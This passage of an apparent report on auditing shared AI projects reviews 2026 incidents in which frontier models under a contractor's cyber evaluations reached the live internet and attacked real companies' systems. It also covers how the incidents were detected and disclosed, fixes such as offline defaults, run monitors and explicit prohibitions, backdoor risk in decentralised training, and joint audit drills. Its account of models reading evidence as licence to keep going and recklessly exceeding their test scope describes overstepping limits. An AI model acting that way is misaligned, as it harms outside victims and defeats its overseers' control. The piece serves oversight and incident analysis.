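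Meta and Anthropic described their responsibility differently. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that both sides could have checked the internet connections and logs more carefully, and that Anthropic would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to get repairs done, but it doesn't settle who should have confirmed that the machines were offline.

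Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured environment points to a problem with supplier management, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would tell us about what models can do. This is only partly right, because part of the problem came from the models, and an audit of Irregular's network alone would have missed that part. In September, Anthropic withdrew some of its earlier claims about what Claude had believed. It now thinks that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their task. Google says its model stopped in all three of its cases. The models and the exact circumstances differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

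### Who noticed, and who told whom

Neither Irregular nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking exercise are also full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

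"Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and Google had also heard by the end of the month. One customer's search therefore seems to have exposed a fault that affected three of its competitors.

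In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One of them recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test built by the same partner. The fault had therefore existed, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed it, roughly twice as long as the July findings suggested. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity.

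The time from discovery to public disclosure varied. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after identifying them. Google's cases became public about seven weeks after Irregular told the company, and only when the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to The Irish Times, Google said it had made sure the three affected companies knew, and didn't think public disclosure was necessary because its models had done no damage. Telling the victims was more urgent, but Irregular's other customers also had an interest in knowing how far the problem had spread.

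Irregular's public statements did not help outsiders much. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, although it later said it had already informed the relevant developers, including Google. It published its own report on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, yet Google did not confirm its cases for another five weeks. A contractor has good reason to let its clients speak first, but outsiders could reasonably have concluded in August that they knew about every developer involved.

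The accounts also disagree on a basic fact, the number of test scenarios involved. Irregular says the issue came from a single scenario, while Anthropic says its three July incidents involved three different ones. Perhaps Irregular meant only the scenario that affected several customers, which is the one its report mainly discusses. Irregular gave no total for the real systems attacked, and The Blaze reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of making several compromises sound like one. An auditor with access to both companies' records could probably resolve this in a day.

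At the AI Security Institute, by contrast, monitoring detected unusual data transfers during the institute's own tests on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The institute was watching its own network, so it didn't have to ask another company what the traffic meant. One case is weak evidence, and this one differed in other ways, but shared responsibility plausibly slows people down.

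### What changed after the intrusions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run offline by default, and somebody should verify this before every evaluation. The instructions should state what the model may not do ("You should not access the internet") rather than make a claim about the environment that could be false. The partner should confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

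These practices would have addressed the July fault at several points, so a mistake in one would not necessarily cause another intrusion. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had spent months strengthening its own systems, and says that weaknesses in them did not contribute to the July incidents. It had judged security at the wrong boundary, since the danger was in a partner's environment.

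Irregular plans to agree in writing with its customers on the setup and assumptions of each test. It is also expanding manual review, creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and preparing a framework for sharing transcripts after an incident. Writing down the assumptions is probably the most useful change, because it gives an auditor a record to compare with the network settings.

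METR's investigation will help establish what happened on Anthropic's side. It runs for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The terms Anthropic has described do not mention access to Irregular's staff or network records. Without that access, METR may be able to explain why Claude acted as it did but not why the machines were online.

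In October the Trump administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes this in one place as a call and in another as an obligation. It is also unclear whether the measure applies to a testing contractor.

### Subcontractors, borders and mismatched records

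A developer usually has no right to inspect a company with which it has no contract. A flow-down clause can extend the audit to subcontractors, but the developer may have to rely on the contractor to enforce it, and it can't ask about a subcontractor it doesn't know about. An auditor can look for unlisted subcontractors in the contractor's invoices and login records. Anyone who bills the contractor every month or regularly logs in to the test machines is probably doing part of the work.

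National law creates a harder problem because it might prevent a lead auditor from sharing some evidence with members of its own team. If the university laboratory is abroad, privacy law may require the patients' consent forms to stay in that country. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if this happens in an office in California.

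Financial regulators have faced a similar obstacle. For years Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB, the US overseer of auditors, from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from US markets, and in December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. The threat of removal mattered because the companies wanted American investors. A developer could put similar pressure on a small foreign supplier that needed its business, but not on a foreign chip maker it couldn't replace.

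Even partners willing to share everything may have records that can't be compared directly. Irregular reported its incidents as a share of advanced simulations. Anthropic counted six runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Both figures may be right, but outsiders can't reconcile them without knowing how Irregular counts a simulation and how many it ran.

The partners can easily prevent much of this at the start of a project by giving each test run a number that appears in everyone's records, setting their clocks to the same time, and keeping logs for the same period. If the contractor deletes its network logs after 30 days and the developer first reads its transcripts after 90, nobody can compare the two.

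Some contributors have no contract with anyone in the project. The lead developer might build its medical model on another company's open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. That other company may not know that the project exists and has usually not agreed to answer an auditor's questions. Such dependence can arise suddenly. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Hugging Face used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate the July attack because it couldn't rely on an American one.

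An auditor can test an open-weight model thoroughly and check that the downloaded file is the one its maker published, but can't demand the training data or interview the people who chose that data. The maker can't recall every copy if it later discovers a fault. The lead developer should treat such a model as an unaudited part and test it more heavily than a model from a partner that has shown auditors its records.

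### Training runs with no complete record

In decentralised training, there may be no organisation that could hand over a full record of the training. Participants in different places download the current weights, train on some of the data with their own machines, and send back a compressed summary of the changes. Software merges these changes into a new version, and the cycle repeats.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a recent run of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave without anybody's approval. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

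6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of the Illinois threshold. The missing record is therefore less dangerous now than it would be in a frontier run, but the law might not be updated in time if such runs grew quickly.

Auditing is hard because each participant knows only about its own machines, while the merging software records the changes it receives but not necessarily what produced them. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1 in 2024, used computers from 30 independent providers on three continents. If each of 30 providers independently has a 95% chance of keeping complete records, the probability that all the records are complete is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. It will usually be lower when participants can join anonymously and leave the next day. Even one missing record can matter,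 because it could hide the few training examples needed to plant a backdoor.

It is also hard to decide whom to audit. The people who wrote the merging software may not own any of the machines, and the owners may not know what the finished model is for. An auditor could examine the software, the rules for accepting changes and the finished model, which would at least establish what the project tried to prevent. Methods for verifying training could add evidence about each participant's work, but the organisers would have to build them into the run from the beginning, because nobody can later collect evidence from a participant who has disappeared.

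### A lead auditor for the whole project

Auditors of large companies have long had to combine work on many subsidiaries, often done by different firms. Under ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, one lead auditor is responsible for the opinion on the whole group. That auditor starts from the risks to the group's accounts, decides what work each subsidiary needs, and helps supervise and review the local auditors' work.

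A lead auditor for the four-partner project would likewise start with the ways the model could harm somebody and trace each one back through the partners. If one risk was a test model escaping onto the internet, the auditor would ask the developer and the contractor which of them confirms the machines are offline. If each named the other, the auditor would have found the fault in an afternoon.

Unlike a parent company, which can order its subsidiaries to cooperate, the lead developer can't give orders to the cloud provider. Every partner would have to accept the lead auditor in its contract and give the auditor the right to compare its records with another partner's. The partners would also need to agree on who chooses the auditor. If the lead developer chooses alone, the auditor may be slow to blame the developer for a failure it shares with a contractor.

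A lead auditor for each project would still not have been enough in the Irregular case. An auditor of Anthropic's project might have found the open connection but would probably have had no right to tell Google about it. Developers that share a contractor could also audit it jointly and all receive the result. A contractor that serves most of the industry needs both arrangements because they cover different gaps.

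The lead auditor also has to decide how far to trust other auditors. Deloitte audited the Italian food group Parmalat but relied on Grant Thornton's audit of a Cayman Islands subsidiary. Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that an account supposed to hold almost €4 billion for that subsidiary did not exist.

A group auditor who relies on another firm's work is expected to check that firm's competence and independence, and to review its evidence on important matters. In an AI project, the lead auditor should also repeat the few most important checks. For example, if the cloud provider's auditor reports that only 12 people can access the model weights, the lead auditor can ask for an access list exported directly from the system that controls logins.

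US rules sometimes let a lead auditor state that another firm audited part of a group of companies, and leave responsibility for that part with the other firm. The disclosure is honest, but the arrangement would be a poor model for AI projects because readers would again have two separate opinions and nobody would be responsible for the handover.

### Whether subcontractors are inside the audit

Firms that run payroll or computing services for other companies often give their customers an auditor's report on their controls. These reports cover subcontractors in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test these controls, and the report names the service the subcontractor provides and states what the subcontractor is assumed to do.

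The inclusive method gives better evidence, but the subcontractor has to cooperate. A freelancer who writes test problems for the contractor can probably agree to this easily. A large cloud provider may refuse, so a carve-out is often the only practical choice. The customer should then get the provider's own report and check that it covers what the first report assumed.

Service reports also list controls that the auditor assumes the customer has in place. In an AI project, the testing contractor's auditor might assume that the developer's instructions match the network settings, while the developer's auditor might assume that the contractor keeps the machines offline. Both auditors could give favourable reports even if both assumptions were false. A lead auditor can compare the lists and look for any duty that each partner has assigned to the other.

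This takes little time and doesn't require access to anyone's secrets, but it depends on each auditor having written down the assumption. Before July 2026, an auditor might have thought it too obvious to write down that a machine described as offline really was offline.

### Testing the handovers together

Partners can find unwritten assumptions by testing a handover together. One partner makes a harmless change or reports an invented problem, and the auditor watches what happens on both sides. For the four-partner project, the tests might look like this:

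| Handover | Assumptions that could conflict | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| University to developer: transcripts | The university expects the developer to delete a transcript if the patient withdraws consent; the developer thinks that consent is permanent | Withdraw the consent of an invented patient, and see whether the transcript disappears from the training data |
| Developer to cloud provider: model weights | The developer expects the provider to cancel old logins; the provider waits for a list of people who have left | Tell the developer's personnel office that a test employee has left, and try the login the next day |
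| Developer to contractor: model and instructions | The developer thinks that the machines are offline; the contractor thinks that the instructions allow for internet access | Try to reach an outside address while both companies watch, and compare the result with the instructions |
| Contractor to developer: test results | The contractor thinks that its result applies to one version; the developer uses it for later versions too | Send a failing result for a dummy version, and see whether anyone stops its release |

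During a drill, the auditor should measure how long each response takes. If the contractor reports an invented intrusion at nine in the morning and the developer's security team hears about it two days later, the notice period in the contract is not working, and it is much better to learn this before a real intrusion.

Joint tests have limits. Partners can rehearse for them, so some tests should be unannounced. The auditor then has to make sure that nobody mistakes the drill for a real emergency and shuts down a service that doctors need. The tests also cover only handovers that somebody has identified, so the lead auditor needs to map the project first. Test results can also go out of date quickly. Somebody could register a website under an invented company's name the day after the auditor checked that none existed, so Irregular now wants to check the names again before every run.
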